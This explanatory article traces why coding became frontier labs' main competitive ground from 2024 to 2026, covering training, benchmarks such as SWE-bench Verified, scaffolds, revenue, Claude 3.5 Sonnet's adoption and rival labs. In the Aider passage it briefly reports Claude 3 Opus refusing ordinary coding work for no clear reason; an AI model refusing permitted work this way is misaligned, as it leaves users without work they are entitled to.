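# Why coding became the leading axis of competition among frontier AI labs, 2024 to 2026

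## How coding models are trained, scored and sold

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. From mid-2024, the best-known frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, increasingly competed over how well their models write software. Coding became their leading axis of competition, meaning the ability they most often compared, worked to improve, and won or lost customers over. By 2026 they were selling programs that take a bug report, work alone for several minutes and return a fix. People disagree about why this happened, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how labs train these models, how the models are scored, and what customers pay for.

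### Training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often part of a word. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes tokens as whole numbers that identify entries in the model's vocabulary. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its next predictions slightly. If the text includes code, the model learns to continue code as well as prose.

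Results from 2021 already showed how much training on code matters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained OpenAI's GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, the website where programmers store and share their work. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of small programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none and GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI whose training text was about 8% GitHub code, solved 11.4%.

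Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Nobody has to write out the right answer beforehand, so long as there is some way of recognising one. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a model that the company trained like this on real programming tasks, with the aim that it should write code in a style people accept and keep running the tests until they pass. (OpenAI reused the name. The Codex of 2021 was a model that completed code, and the Codex of 2025 is an agent.)

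### From completing a line to fixing a bug

Descendants of the first Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that proposes the next few lines while a programmer types. It takes the text around the cursor and returns one suggestion. As Chen and colleagues point out, an autocomplete tool has no tests to check its suggestion against, so the programmer accepts or ignores it. The programmer also has to find the right file, run the program and notice if it still doesn't work.

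A coding agent takes over those jobs too. It is a model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and repeats until a task is done. In one real bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns a typed formula into an algebraic expression, crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. According to the error message, the function used a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. Autocomplete might help a programmer fix this bug, but only after the programmer has found the faulty line.

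An agent would probably work in the same order as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on a similar bug, in a run that Anthropic logged. It lists the project's files to find where `kernS` lives. It then writes and runs a short script containing the user's formula to reproduce the crash, so that it can test a repair later. It edits the function so that `kern` always has a value before it is used, then runs the script again. If the script still crashes, the model reads the new error message and tries something else. Once the script handles the formula correctly, the agent submits its work. Claude took 12 steps in the logged run, and its fix passed the project's tests. Other tasks took more than 100 steps, and on some the model kept trying until it reached its context limit.

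The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or, by many engineers, the harness), gives it tools, runs the script, opens the file, saves the edit and passes the results back. Bolin describes the loop for OpenAI's agent. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the reply requests a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to everything that came before, and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no request.

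Each round therefore makes the next prompt longer. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, so OpenAI's scaffold replaces the history with a shorter one once the token count passes a set limit. An agent also uses far more tokens than autocomplete, which greatly affects the labs' income.

### HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified

Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python problems. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to so many published exercises. For each problem, the model receives a function's name and a short description, writes the body, and passes if the code passes all the tests, which average 7.7 per problem. One problem, which can be solved in a single line, is to add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list.

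HumanEval also popularised a way of counting. The score "pass@1" is the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt, and "pass@k" is the share for which at least one of *k* attempts works. To estimate it, the researchers generate *n* attempts at a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* include a correct one. They then average over all the problems. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex went from 28.8% to 70.2%.

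Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test models on work closer to a programmer's job than writing self-contained one-line functions. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The average project in the set has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, and the average human fix changed about 33 lines. Claude 2, the best model they tried, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

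Flaws in the benchmark caused some of those failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a test that required a warning in one exact wording, which the issue never mentioned and no model could have guessed. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each. It then selected 500 of the tasks that passed.

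For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood just before the human fix. It doesn't see that fix or the tests that came with it. When it finishes or reaches a limit, it submits a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and should now succeed. For the SymPy bug, the new test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for the user's formula. The "pass-to-pass" tests worked before and must still work, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. A patch gets full credit if it passes every test and none otherwise, regardless of code quality. The final score is the percentage of tasks resolved, so each task counts for a fifth of a percentage point.

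Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that, to run the test fairly, the research group cuts off network access and deletes the part of the project's history that came after the issue, because that part contains the human solution.

A high score on SWE-bench Verified shows less than the phrase "real-world software engineering" suggests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that human screeners judged 39% of the tasks to be under 15 minutes' work for an experienced engineer and another 52% to be under an hour. Bug fixes make up 87% of the set, and nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The benchmark therefore measures small, clearly described repairs to famous Python projects, which is still much more than HumanEval measures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)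 says that the score became a standard entry in announcements of new frontier models. In September 2026 the best result on *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from the independent testing firm Vals AI, was 97%, which leaves little room for improvement. The firm no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

### Why the scaffold affects a score

Since a model acts only through its scaffold, a SWE-bench score measures the two together. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of the issues in an easier subset of the benchmark with an early scaffold built around document retrieval, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR.

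Small details in a coding model's tools add up to differences in its score. Anthropic noticed that models sometimes got file locations wrong after moving to another folder, so it made its editing tool require the full path. The same tool replaces a passage only if it finds exactly one match, and otherwise returns an error message so that the model can try again. In a comparison compiled in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, resolved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a bare scaffold called mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% with a better-equipped one.

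With newer models, the gap between scaffolds has narrowed, at least in the share of tasks solved. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models under three scaffolds on 642 harder tasks, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success. The choice of model explained only 2.7%, so the result may reflect how alike the three models were as much as how little scaffolds matter. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tried three alternatives to mini-SWE-agent on each of four models, and none raised the pass rate. The scaffold still affects token use and cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, but up to 40-fold differences in the tokens used per solved task. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% at $1.36 a task under mini-SWE-agent, and 76.4% at $0.65 under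 OpenAI's own Codex.

A few points can still matter a good deal when the top three models on that leaderboard are within one point of each other. *Position* (2026) calls a score uninformative if only the model is named. That seems too strong for a jump from 2% to 50%, which no scaffold alone explains, but about right when a lab uses its own scaffold and claims first place by one point.

### How a lab earns money from coding

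A lab can sell tokens to other firms, which build coding tools on its models. The best-known of these tools is Cursor, a code editor with AI features. The price of tokens depends on the model. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, lists Claude Opus 5.5 in late 2026 at $4 per million tokens that the model reads and $20 per million that it writes. The toolmaker pays the lab for the tokens and sets its own prices for users.

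A lab can also offer its own coding agent directly to programmers. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April with a version of Codex that runs on the programmer's own machine, and in May with one that runs in the cloud. A lab that does this competes with some of the firms that buy its tokens.

Subscriptions are the third source of income. For a fixed monthly fee, from $20 for Claude Pro to $200 for the largest individual plan, customers can use both the chatbot and the coding agent up to a limit. Subscriptions overlap with the sale of agents, since many people use Claude Code or Codex through a subscription and pay extra only beyond the limit. Usage charges, including those for uses other than coding, brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

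Agents increase usage charges. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI found that Claude Opus 5 used an average of 1.09 million tokens per task, at a cost of $1.29. A company whose programmers give agents ten such tasks a day instead of one pays roughly ten times as much, even with no new users.

Labs tend to announce their income as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a formula that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews obtained from an unnamed source and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. A firm with $100 million in usage sales over 28 days and $20 million a month from subscriptions would announce a run-rate of $1.54 billion after about $120 million in actual sales. When a company is growing fast, its run-rate is much higher than the revenue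 it has earned. Sacra puts Anthropic's run-rate at $80 billion at the end of October 2026, while the company earned $33.2 billion in revenue from January to September.

### The question and five explanations

Frontier labs competed harder over coding than over other abilities of language models, such as drafting contracts, tutoring children, translating novels or answering medical questions. There are five main explanations, and more than one may be true. First, a computer can test code within minutes and at little cost, so labs can train a model on huge numbers of attempts without paying people to judge them. Second, programmers and their employers proved willing to pay large and growing bills for models that code well. Third, adoption and feedback are fast, because developers try a new model within days of its release and quickly find where it fails. Fourth, the labs want to automate AI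 research, which consists largely of writing and running software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the document that Anthropic filed before its share sale as making this the core of the business plan. Fifth, code is a tool for nearly all other work on a computer, so a model that can write and run programs can also analyse a spreadsheet, search a thousand documents or operate other software.

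## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the shift among developers in 2024

In the second half of 2024, many programmers and toolmakers moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any explanation of why coding became the leading axis of competition has to be consistent with this shift. Anthropic's measured lead was smaller and briefer than developers' enthusiasm suggests.

### Spring 2024

In the spring of 2024, the leading models had similar coding scores, with OpenAI's slightly ahead. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, GPT-4o scored 90.2% and GPT-4 Turbo 87.1%, according to figures Anthropic collected in its model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family*. Anthropic's best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 84.9%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early version of Meta's Llama 3 each scored 84.1%.

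The case for ranking Opus first was stronger among users of Aider, an open-source tool for editing code by chatting with a model. Aider's developers test models on 133 Python exercises and allow two tries at each, showing the model the output of any failed tests before the second. In Aider's results of March 2024, Opus completed a record 68.4%, only a few points more than GPT-4 Turbo. The two scored about the same on first tries. Opus was also slower and more expensive, and it sometimes refused to work on ordinary code for no clear reason. The mid-priced Claude 3 Sonnet did about as well as the much older GPT-3.5. Aider's *Releases* page shows that the developers made GPT-4o the default on 13 May, the day OpenAI released it.

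### The June release

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. It ran twice as fast as Claude 3 Opus and cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, judged it probably the best model available and listed the equivalent prices for GPT-4o ($5 and $15) and Claude 3 Opus ($15 and $75).

Input prices matter most for agents, because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. At those list prices, a job in which the model read 500,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 cost $8.25 with Opus, $2.65 with GPT-4o and $1.65 with the new Sonnet. In July, Anthropic doubled the longest reply developers could request from Sonnet to 8,192 tokens (Willison, 2024), so it could write longer files in a single reply.

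The new model's lead over GPT-4o on standard tests was tiny. It scored 92.0% on HumanEval, solving three more of the 164 problems than GPT-4o, but trailed on a set of competition mathematics problems, 71.1% to 76.6%. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page lists the June Sonnet at 130 and GPT-4o at 128 on a general index that combines many benchmarks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's more striking result came on Anthropic's internal evaluation of agents fixing code, where it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Opus and 21% for the previous Sonnet. Like SWE-bench, the evaluation used real pull requests from open-source projects and graded the model with tests it couldn't see. A typical task involved three or four files, and some involved as many as twenty. Anthropic published scores on this evaluation only for Claude models, so they show a large improvement within the Claude range but don't allow a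 direct comparison with GPT-4o.

Raters who chatted with the models saw a smaller change. The new Sonnet's win rate against Opus was 60% in coding, compared with 82% in law, as judged by legal experts.

### The October upgrade

On 22 October Anthropic replaced the model with a better one under the same name, at the same price and speed. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 33.4% to 49.0%, or 78 more issues resolved. The previous best on the benchmark's public leaderboard was 45.2%, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, which gave the new model a lead of 19 issues over its nearest competitor.

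| Test | Claude 3 Opus | 3.5 Sonnet, June | 3.5 Sonnet, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python problems) | 84.9% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Anthropic's internal coding-agent test | 38% | 64% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| TAU-bench (simulated airline customer service) | 34.5% | 36.0% | 46.0% |

The HumanEval score barely changed between June and October, while the other three scores, all from tests that require many steps and the use of tools, rose by at least ten points. (On TAU-bench's easier retail tasks the gain was smaller, from 62.6% to 69.2%.) Raters who compared the two models on coding in conversation also found little difference, preferring the October model with a win rate of 52%. Someone who asked both versions for a short function might not have noticed an improvement.

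Anthropic deliberately kept the scaffold behind the 49% simple. It built on SWE-Agent, an existing framework, and gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, along with a prompt that suggested an approach but didn't fix the order of steps. Anthropic's engineers reviewed the attempts and found that the new version corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions instead of repeating the same mistake as the older ones had.

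Anthropic ran all its models in this scaffold, so the rise from 33.4% to 49.0% is a fair measure of change in the model, though the engineers had tuned the scaffold for the newest one. The comparison with the 45.2% system is less direct because that system used its own scaffold. Anthropic also said its model scored higher than o1-preview, the early version of a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in September. But it left the o1 models out of its broader tables, saying that they compute at length before answering and are hard to compare with ordinary models.

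### How coding tools adopted the model

Toolmakers adopted Claude 3.5 Sonnet quickly. Sourcegraph offered the June model to paying users of Cody, its coding assistant, on the day it was released (Isken, 2024, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now available for Cody*). By October it was Cody's default, and Sourcegraph switched the default to the upgraded version on 22 October, the day that version was released (Isken, 2024, *The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now available for Cody*).

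The June release led to the creation of Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor. Its founder, Saoud Rizwan, built it for an Anthropic hackathon ten days after the launch, according to Cillers Developer Experience's *Meet Saoud Rizwan, Founder/CEO at Cline*. He called it Claude Dev, lost the contest, and posted the tool on Reddit, where it found a large audience. Liang (2024) reported in *Is New Claude Sonnet 3.5 the Best Model for Coding?* that both Cline and Aider moved to the upgraded Sonnet in October. Aider's move gave an Anthropic model the place that GPT-4o had taken in May.

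The best evidence that the model itself made a difference is the history of bolt.new, a website that builds apps from a typed description. According to Contrary Research, StackBlitz built a prototype in February 2024 but shelved it because the models of the day weren't good enough. The company got early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and committed to the product in July. It launched bolt.new on 3 October, when it was weeks from closing, according to Poyar's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months*. Contrary Research puts annual recurring revenue (subscription income scaled to a year) at $20 million within two months of launch, while Latent Space's *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents* puts it at more than $8 million after two months. Either figure is remarkable for a company that had stalled at $0.7 million. This history doesn't show whether GPT-4o, which also came out after the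 February prototype, would have been good enough.

GitHub Copilot was the most important product to adopt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the least likely, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Copilot had launched on OpenAI's Codex and later used several GPT models (GitHub, *Bringing developer choice to Copilot with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). On 29 October, GitHub said it would let Copilot users choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Silicon Republic, *GitHub Copilot brings in AI models from OpenAI rivals*, 2024). The announcement also added Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1-preview and o1-mini, so GitHub was offering a choice of models rather than endorsing Claude as the best.

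The date of the shift at Cursor, the AI code editor, is less clear. After OpenAI released o1-preview in September, Cursor users were already comparing it with Sonnet in a forum thread called *O1-preview vs Claide-3.5-sonnet*. The user who started the thread found o1-preview much better and was puzzled that people online considered Claude the most advanced model for coding. Another user recommended o1-mini over both.

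### Why the preference outlasted o1

Defaults and menus show which models toolmakers chose to offer, but not which ones most programmers used. In February 2025 Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described Sonnet as developers' preferred model worldwide since June 2024, but gave no figures. Individual reports were favorable but mixed. One programmer quoted by Liang sent the October model 44.8 million tokens in a day and had to warn it only three or four times about overwriting important code. Another complained that it would change one function without mentioning five others that then needed changes. Schmalbach, in *The New Claude 3.5 Sonnet is Lazy When Given Large Context*, found that the model did less of the work as a conversation grew.

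For most of the autumn, though, test results supported developers who preferred Sonnet. OpenAI had released only o1-preview and o1-mini, and the October Sonnet ranked first on Aider's exercises, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github Aider-AI/aider v0.60.0*.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet first faced a rival with clearly better scores in December 2024. OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December and began offering it to outside developers on 17 December. On Aider Polyglot, a newer and harder set of exercises, o1 scored 62% and the October Sonnet 52%, according to Epoch AI's *o1* page. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The same page lists its estimates as 39 minutes for o1 and 21 for Sonnet. Willison reported that a preview of V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek,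 also passed Sonnet on Aider's leaderboard later that month. Anthropic released Sonnet's successor on 24 February 2025. Developers who preferred Claude were therefore choosing it over a rival with clearly better scores for less than three months, not the half-year that its reputation implies.

Cost and delay probably explain much of that survival. OpenAI's o1 models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Willison (2024) noted at their launch that the improvement came with major trade-offs in cost and performance. A programmer with one hard question may be happy to wait, but an agent might call the model fifty times to fix a bug, and each call adds to the delay and the bill. Even after Anthropic added extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running Aider's benchmark on that model cost $36.83, far less than on o1 at its high setting (Willison, 2025, *Aider Polyglot leaderboard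 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*).

The o1 models also worked poorly with existing tools. Aider can apply an edit only if the model writes it in an agreed format, and its developers had to loosen that requirement because o1 often didn't follow it. OpenAI had presented o1 as a model for hard puzzles. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) leads with competitive programming, a mathematics olympiad qualifier and science questions. Solving a short, self-contained contest problem is a different task from fixing a bug in a codebase of thousands of files written by other people.

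Habit may have helped Claude too, since tools such as Cline had been built around it. I doubt habit mattered much, because Copilot and Cody users could switch models from a menu.

Developers' preference for Claude over Gemini is easier to explain, because Google's 2024 models had no comparable lead in coding. Gemini 1.5 Pro could process two million tokens at once, ten times as many as Claude, and it scored higher than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics, according to Epoch AI. But the experimental Gemini model Google released in December ranked below both o1 and DeepSeek's preview model on Aider's leaderboard.

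### Why the model coded well

Anthropic published detailed results but very little about its training methods. Scale alone is unlikely to explain the June model. Anthropic tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach the fourfold increase that would have triggered a full round of safety tests. Anthropic attributed the model's progress on risk-related tests, which included writing code, to "incremental training and elicitation techniques", where elicitation means getting more out of abilities a model already has.

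Anthropic gives the October version the same knowledge cutoff as the earlier one, April 2024, so newer text from the internet probably didn't cause the improvement. Since price and speed were also unchanged, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic took the same or a very similar pretrained model and gave it more or better reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools. The new version also improved at customer service tasks, which fits this explanation because those tasks also require a model to call tools and recover from errors. This is still an inference, since Anthropic has not published which tasks it used, how many there were, how it scored the attempts, or how much of the improvement came from coding tasks in particular.

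### Claude Code

On 24 February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the same price as its predecessor, along with a limited preview of Claude Code, its first coding agent. Claude Code runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and can send finished changes to GitHub. Like the October scaffold, it works mainly by running commands and editing files, but a programmer can watch and step in.

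Anthropic said it had put somewhat less effort into mathematics and programming contests for the new model and more into the work businesses do. It also reported that Cursor found Claude "once again" the best at real coding tasks, wording that suggests Cursor thought Claude had fallen behind for a time. Until then Anthropic had seen most agentic coding through other companies' products. It said the preview was meant to help it better understand how developers use Claude, and that their feedback would shape future models.

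## How rival labs turned to coding in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released a terminal agent in April 2025, two months after Anthropic previewed Claude Code, but it didn't put coding ahead of its other products for almost another year. Anthropic's rivals moved at different speeds, but all came to treat programmers as important customers, even though most people who use AI models never ask them for code.

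### OpenAI

The terminal agent, Codex CLI, was a modest open-source program that ran on existing OpenAI models, such as o3. OpenAI committed more to the cloud agent that followed on 16 May, building a version of o3 for it called codex-1. The agent ran each task in its own isolated cloud workspace, loaded with the customer's code. A task took between one and 30 minutes, so a programmer could hand over several at once and check the results later. OpenAI's own engineers mostly gave it repetitive, clearly defined jobs, such as renaming things and writing tests.

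ChatGPT had already become a multibillion-dollar business in large part because programmers used it to write, check and fix code, according to *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software*, an article in The Information. Competition from Anthropic was leading OpenAI to put more effort into its programming tools.

OpenAI tried to buy a coding product as well. It first approached Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, which didn't want to sell. In May 2025 OpenAI signed an exclusive $3 billion deal for Windsurf, another code editor with AI features. *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported on 11 July that the exclusivity period had run out and that Windsurf's leaders were going to Google. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, the deal failed partly because Microsoft, which owns Windsurf's direct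 competitor GitHub Copilot, would have gained access to Windsurf's technology through its agreement with OpenAI.

That summer OpenAI was a long way behind Anthropic among developers who chose models for themselves. A rough measure comes from OpenRouter, which developers use to send requests to models from more than 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's share of spending on programming there rose from roughly 2% in July 2025 to about 8% in late November. Anthropic's share was above 60% for most of that time and first fell below it in the week of 17 November. These figures exclude people who used Codex or Claude Code through a subscription, so they show the direction of change more reliably than its size.

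Interest in coding agents jumped over the winter holidays. In January 2026 Axios' *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* described a surge of enthusiasm for Claude Code among engineers and hobbyists. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that the models had improved noticeably but not hugely, and that the main cause was the holiday, which gave people time to set up the tool and experiment. Willison gave the models more credit. He thought OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had each improved just enough to cross an invisible line in what they could do.

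OpenAI's emergency that winter, however, was about its chatbot. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late November 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with a "code red", Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Altman put other projects aside to improve ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*. Judging by what worried OpenAI's executives in December 2025, labs were competing mainly on the quality of general-purpose chatbots.

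By March 2026, OpenAI's leaders were worried about Anthropic. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the meeting, reported that she called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and that the company would concentrate on coding and business customers. Sam Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were deciding which projects to cut back. Former OpenAI employees described a period of confusion in which computing power moved unpredictably from team to team.

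Simo had reason to worry. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) cited data from Ramp, which handles business expenses. Among the AI chatbot invoices that Ramp sees, Anthropic's share rose from just over 10% to more than 60% in the year to February 2026, while OpenAI's fell from almost 90% to about 35%. Ramp's customers may not be typical of all businesses, but it is hard to explain such a large change by the choice of sample.

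The side quests included the Sora video app, the Atlas web browser, shopping tools and ChatGPT Health. OpenAI dropped only some of them. It planned to move video generation into ChatGPT after the separate Sora app failed to keep its audience. But Tech Brew found that work on hardware and on an "adult mode" for ChatGPT was continuing, and in April the company released a new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

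Codex use was already growing fast when Simo spoke. In early March it had 1.6 million weekly users, more than three times as many as in early February, when OpenAI released a new model for it, GPT-5.3 Codex. Simo soon reported more than two million, about four times the January figure, which implies roughly half a million users at the start of the year. In April OpenAI let Codex operate other programs on a Mac with its own cursor, remember earlier sessions and connect to more than 90 other products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) noted that some of the new features resembled recent additions to Claude Code.

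By 2 June Codex had more than five million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what becomes of code written by agents, cites an estimate that Claude Code had a similar number. If that estimate is right, Codex had caught up with Claude Code in users within about a year of its launch. It may still have done less work, since a weekly user might run one task or several hundred.

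### Google

Google hired the people OpenAI had wanted from Windsurf: the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff. They joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, to work on coding agents. Google paid about $2.4 billion, which included a licence to Windsurf's technology but no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). The licence wasn't exclusive, and three days later Cognition, the maker of a coding agent called Devin, bought the rest of Windsurf. Google had paid four-fifths of OpenAI's offer without getting the company, which suggests it thought such people were scarce.

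A year later Google was still trying to catch up. At its 2026 developer conference it presented coding and agents as central to its strategy. It introduced Antigravity 2.0, a tool that runs several agents in parallel, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model it promoted for coding. It also began selling a developer subscription for about $100 a month. Yet its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded in an interview that Google was somewhat behind in agentic coding and long-running tasks, and named price as its advantage. This account comes from the Korean news site Digital Today's summary of a CNBC report of 1 June.

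Google was behind in agents, but it had plenty of coding customers. Its share of programming spending on OpenRouter held at about 15% from July to November 2025, roughly twice the share OpenAI had reached by November.

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google also rents out computing power through a cloud business, which gives it another reason to compete. Analysts quoted by Digital Today expect programmers who adopt a company's coding tool to start using its models and cloud services too. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson called the contest "absolutely critical" for both Google and Microsoft.

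### Microsoft, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs

Microsoft began the period with the best-known coding product, Copilot, but no leading model of its own. Because Copilot users can choose among other labs' models, Microsoft can keep its customers whichever lab has the best model, but it depends on companies that now sell rival tools. In June 2026 it was about to introduce its own coding model for Copilot, and it planned to charge more customers by usage, at lower prices than its competitors.

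xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, competed on price. It released a model specifically for programming, Grok Code Fast 1, and gave it away for a time. By late November 2025 the model was handling more tokens on OpenRouter than any other reasoning model, even after Aubakirova and colleagues excluded use during the free launch period. In 2026 Cursor signed a partnership with SpaceX, another of Musk's companies.

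There is little evidence about Meta. Garfinkle mentions that the company was hiring researchers away from OpenAI in the summer of 2025, but it could have wanted them for almost any plan.

The Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the models. On OpenRouter, these Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. In mid-2025 they handled most of the coding done with open-weight models, largely because of Qwen 3 Coder, a programming model from Alibaba. Programming and other technical subjects made up 39% of their use, slightly more than roleplay (about 33%), in which people chat with invented characters or write stories with them. The labs were clearly competing for programmers, but proprietary models, above all Claude, still handled most of the programming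 on OpenRouter.

### Who leads in December 2026

No lab has an undisputed lead on coding tests. The best models score too close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified for it to rank them, and the three models tested on the harder tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 scored almost the same.

Reputation separates the labs more clearly than scores do. In April 2026 SiliconANGLE described Claude Code as the de facto leader among most businesses, and in June Digital Today still put Anthropic first in the market, with OpenAI competing hard and Google behind. But reputations can lag behind the models, as Anthropic's did after OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. They also matter less when customers can switch easily. CJ Desai, chief executive of the database company MongoDB, said his company uses several AI tools at once and avoids long contracts so it can move to a better one.

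### How much AI use is coding

Three sets of data give very different figures. The lowest comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which classified a sample of ChatGPT messages for OpenAI. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, gives a much higher figure, and The Decoder summarised its data for February 2026. The highest comes from Aubakirova and colleagues' study of OpenRouter.

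| | ChatGPT study | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenRouter study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data | July 2025 | February 2026 | November 2025 |
| Sample | 1.5 million messages | 1 million conversations | About 0.25% of prompts, from users who opted in |
| What the share measures | Messages | Conversations | Tokens |
| Coding share | 4.2% | 35% | Over 50% |
| Main omission | Business accounts | Other companies' models | People who go directly to a lab's own products |

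Much of the difference comes from who was sampled. The ChatGPT study covered only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, as ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* points out, and more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate sample, with technical help of all kinds accounting for 9% of conversations and writing for 33%. Nearly all the technical help (97%) was for work, so a sample without business accounts will tend to miss it.

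OpenAI has since acknowledged in *Signals individual data* (2026) that its figures for individual accounts leave out Codex and business plans, and so probably understate technical use. The company's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. A programmer who switches from pasting code into ChatGPT to giving Codex whole tasks lowers the share of coding in ChatGPT's data, even while using AI for more coding.

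The Anthropic figure has the opposite bias. Programmers had preferred Claude since 2024, so they are overrepresented among its users. The index shows what Anthropic's customers do, but it is weak evidence of demand for AI in general. An earlier edition found that coding made up 36% of use on Claude.ai, the chatbot, and 44% of traffic through the API, the channel by which other software calls the model (eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*). In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coding was still shifting from the chatbot to more automated work through the API, while use of the chatbot was becoming more varied. The chatbot's ten most common tasks fell from 24% of its traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026.

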